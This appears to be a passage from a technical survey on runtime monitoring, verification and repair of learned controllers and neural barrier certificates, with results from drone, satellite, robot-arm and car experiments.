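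*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents two such monitors, neither of which needs the equations of motion. CertPM tests the conditions at each measured state and estimates the rate of change from two successive measurements. PredPM estimates how soon the system could reach a state that breaks a condition, given a maximum acceleration. It takes more computation than CertPM because it solves an optimisation problem at every measurement.

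The main test used a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. The researchers monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the controller and certificate on the flagged states, and measured the results on 50 further runs.

| Monitor used for retraining | States flagged | Time spent safe | Time the rate condition held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Flags unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
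| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, most sensitive of three settings | 1,000 | 99.09% | 91.67% |

The certificate made the flagged states more useful for retraining, but it would have been a poor safety alarm. Before retraining, the drone was in an unsafe state 6% of the time, while the rate condition failed 55% of the time, so the condition failed while the drone was safe at least 49% of the time. Retraining comes with no guarantee, although Yu and colleagues never saw it make a controller worse.

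### Verifying a certificate during operation

CertPM checks individual states. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check a whole region ahead of the system instead:

1. Compute a cone that contains every state the system could reach within the lookahead time. This needs the limits on the controller's actions but not the controller itself.
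2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, raise no alarm.
3. If it does, search between the current state and an unsafe state for a point where B = 0.
4. Check the conditions on the linear piece of the network around that point, then on the neighbouring pieces inside the cone. Raise an alarm if any of them fails.

The lookahead must also cover the time the checks take. Suppose measurements arrive every 0.1 seconds and a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop. A check may take almost the full 0.1 seconds, and its result has to remain valid until the next check finishes, which may be almost 0.2 seconds after the first one started. The monitor must therefore look 2.2 seconds ahead, the stopping time plus two intervals.

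The test case was a satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Offline verification proved two small certificates correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It found a fault in the largest one within 6 seconds and reached no result on a fourth in two hours. The monitor averaged at most 16 milliseconds per step and also found faults in that fourth certificate.

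The monitor raised no alarms for the two correct certificates in any of 323 runs. For the largest certificate, the number of alarms depended heavily on the lookahead.

| Lookahead | Runs with an alarm, out of 323 |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 |
| 8 s | 31 |
| 12 s | 68 |
| 16 s | 124 |
| 20 s | 181 |

The certificate was equally faulty in every row, but a longer lookahead gives a larger cone, which is more likely to contain one of the faults. An alarm means that a condition fails somewhere in the cone, though the satellite may never go there. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that checks take longer near the edge of the certified region, and that a system close to that edge may leave the region before a backup controller can react.

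### When the disturbances are random

With random disturbances, a single step cannot show that a certificate is wrong. The barrier certificates used to bound a violation probability only require that B does not rise on average, so a valid certificate can still rise by chance. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, therefore collect evidence over a whole run. Their evidence score M starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

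1 + λ · (change in B)

where the monitor chooses λ before the step happens. If the certificate is valid, M cannot rise on average either, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Raising an alarm at 20 keeps the false-alarm probability within 5% per run, however long the run lasts.

In the simplest version, M is the current value of B divided by its starting value, so the alarm is raised when B reaches 20 times its starting value. An adaptive version chooses a larger λ when B has recently been rising. With valid certificates, the highest alarm rate among 1,000 starting states was 4.8% for the simple version and 0.9% for the adaptive one.

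The researchers also tested the adaptive version with certificates that no longer held, and measured what happened if the system stopped at the alarm. The robot arm in the last row follows a learned policy that takes camera images and written instructions as input. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the arm's hand.

| Test | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs, no stop | Unsafe runs, stop at alarm |
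|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated system, new disturbance | 47.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated system, faulty certificate | 46.7% | 42.9% | 22.7% |
| Robot arm, injected faults | 76.1% | 46.1% | 10.6% |

In the first row, the certificate was invalid, but no run left the safe set, so every alarm was false as a warning of a violation. In the other rows, the monitor missed some violations because they happened too fast. In some runs, the arm left its permitted area within 35 to 39 steps, before M had grown enough to trigger an alarm. In the one-step example, the adaptive version could never fire because it sets λ to 0 on the first step.

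For the arm, Cao and colleagues set the monitor to trigger more easily early in a run. This setting raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although none occurred in the runs without faults. With the standard setting, 22.2% of the faulty runs would have become unsafe. The monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step. Like a threshold monitor, it can miss a violation that begins and ends between two measurements.

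### What each method misses and over-reports

| Method | Misses | Over-reports | In the one-step example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline reachability | violations that need something outside the model | violations from spurious states or very unlikely disturbances | misses none; with exact sets, 20% of starts count as dangerous |
| Threshold monitor | violations hidden by noise or between samples | safe states near the limit | with noise of 0.03, misses 19% of violations; 26% of alarms are false |
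| Short-horizon reachability | violations beyond the horizon, or from a wrong model or state estimate | states from which only rare disturbances cause a violation | misses none; 23 alarms in 24 are false |
| Learned predictor | states on the wrong side of the learned boundary | the same rare cases, plus its own errors | with the boundary at 0.85, misses 6% of violations; 18 alarms in 19 are false |
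| Certificate check | violations too fast for the evidence, or that a probabilistic certificate allows | faults in the certificate that never lead to a violation | adaptive statistical version never fires |

Offline reachability and the reachability monitor use the same model, so a mistake in it can cause both to fail. In the one-step example, if the model limits w to at most 0.5, neither detects any danger. A threshold monitor does not rely on that limit and would flag most of the violations. This makes it the best check on an offline analysis, even though it is the simplest of the monitors.

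### When a log and an offline figure disagree

A monitor's log and an offline figure can differ without either being wrong. For example, an upper bound of 20% on the probability of a violation is consistent with an alarm rate of 0.9%. A log with no violations may also just cover too few runs. In the example, it takes about 360 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, and about 1,440 to have the same chance of seeing one deeper than 0.05.

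If the logged violations exceed what the analysis allows, sensor noise is the first thing to check. With noise of 0.03, a threshold monitor flags 0.91% of the example's runs, close to the true 0.83% because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. They do not cancel out for deeper violations, so the log shows 0.28% of runs going more than 0.05 over the limit when the true figure is 0.21%. Readings also exceed 1.1, the highest state the system can reach, about four times in 10,000 runs.

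Some differences are too large to be explained by noise or chance. For noise to produce a reading of 1.3, the error would have to be at least 0.2, nearly seven standard deviations, so either the sensor failed or the system did something that the model rules out. If the sensor was working, that one run refutes the offline bound, however many other runs agree with it. Testing an alarm rate takes more data. About nine alarms are expected in 1,000 runs, and 20 or more would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such logs.

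The two figures also have to count the same thing, but a log may record one 20-step violation as 20 alarms. The log may also come from easier conditions than the analysis assumed. If operators never start the example system above 0.8, it will never break its limit, and the log will contain no data on starts above 0.8.

Interventions make a log harder to interpret. Suppose a reachability monitor switches to a backup controller at every alarm, and the log shows alarms on 20% of runs but no violations. An engineer cannot tell from the log alone whether the alarms were unnecessary or the backup controller prevented violations. The engineer can use a model to estimate what would have happened without the switch, or record alarms without acting on them during tests where a violation does no harm.

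### Repairing the controller instead

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where simulation and reachability analysis disagreed in this way. A simulated car steered past two obstacles in 1,000 random runs without a violation, but the reachability analysis reported a possible violation at the third step. Both results can be correct, because 1,000 runs without a violation only show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.3%. The analysis may have found a rare violation or reported a spurious one.

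Their method, ReachECO, changes the controller until the analysis passes, so the engineer does not have to find out which it was. It works on controllers that divide the states into cells and use one fixed action in each, which makes it possible to change one cell without affecting the others. The procedure is:

1. Compute forward reachable sets until some box of states could become unsafe at the next step.
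2. Look for a different action that keeps this box safe.
3. If there is none, go back a step and look for an action there that keeps the system safe for two steps. Keep going back as far as necessary.
4. Combine the changes so that each cell has a single action, staying close to the original controller where possible.
5. Repeat the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

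ReachECO also records states from which no action can prevent a violation, so it does not search them again. It always finishes, returning either a controller it has proved safe for the model or "unknown".

A version of the one-step example shows both outcomes. Ten equal cells cover the starts, and each cell uses the network's action at its upper edge. In the cell from 0.8 to 0.9, that action is −0.45, and x1 can reach 1.05. Changing the action to −0.5, the strongest available, lowers the maximum to 1, which is within the limit. In the cell from 0.9 to 1, the controller already uses −0.5, and x1 can still reach 1.1. There is no earlier step to change, so ReachECO returns "unknown". If the engineer permits only starts up to 0.9, the repair succeeds.

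| Task | Controllers repaired or certified | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 5 | 12.6% on average | 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car with two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 s |

No tool in the yearly competition has verified the docking benchmark's own controller over its full starting region. Kresse and colleagues trained three different controllers, whose fixed actions are easier to analyse, and certified them from a larger region until they docked. One of the three controllers needed no changes.

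Kresse and colleagues compare the repaired controller to a *shield*, a monitor that overrides dangerous actions. ReachECO computes the overrides in advance and builds them into the controller, so the running system needs no backup controller or safety calculations. However, the repaired controller cannot detect when the real system departs from the model, so a threshold monitor is still useful.

The search becomes slow when the mistake lies many steps before the violation. On a smaller version of the cruise-control task, repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO did not record hopeless states, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when the researchers supplied all of them at the start. The test systems were also small. The bounds on their motion were fairly coarse, so some repairs probably removed violations that could never happen.

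An engineer who accepts mild violations can define the unsafe set as the states where g exceeds the tolerance, which leaves fewer cells to repair. In the ten-cell example, no cell needs repair at a tolerance of 0.1, and only the cell from 0.9 to 1 needs it at a tolerance of 0.05.
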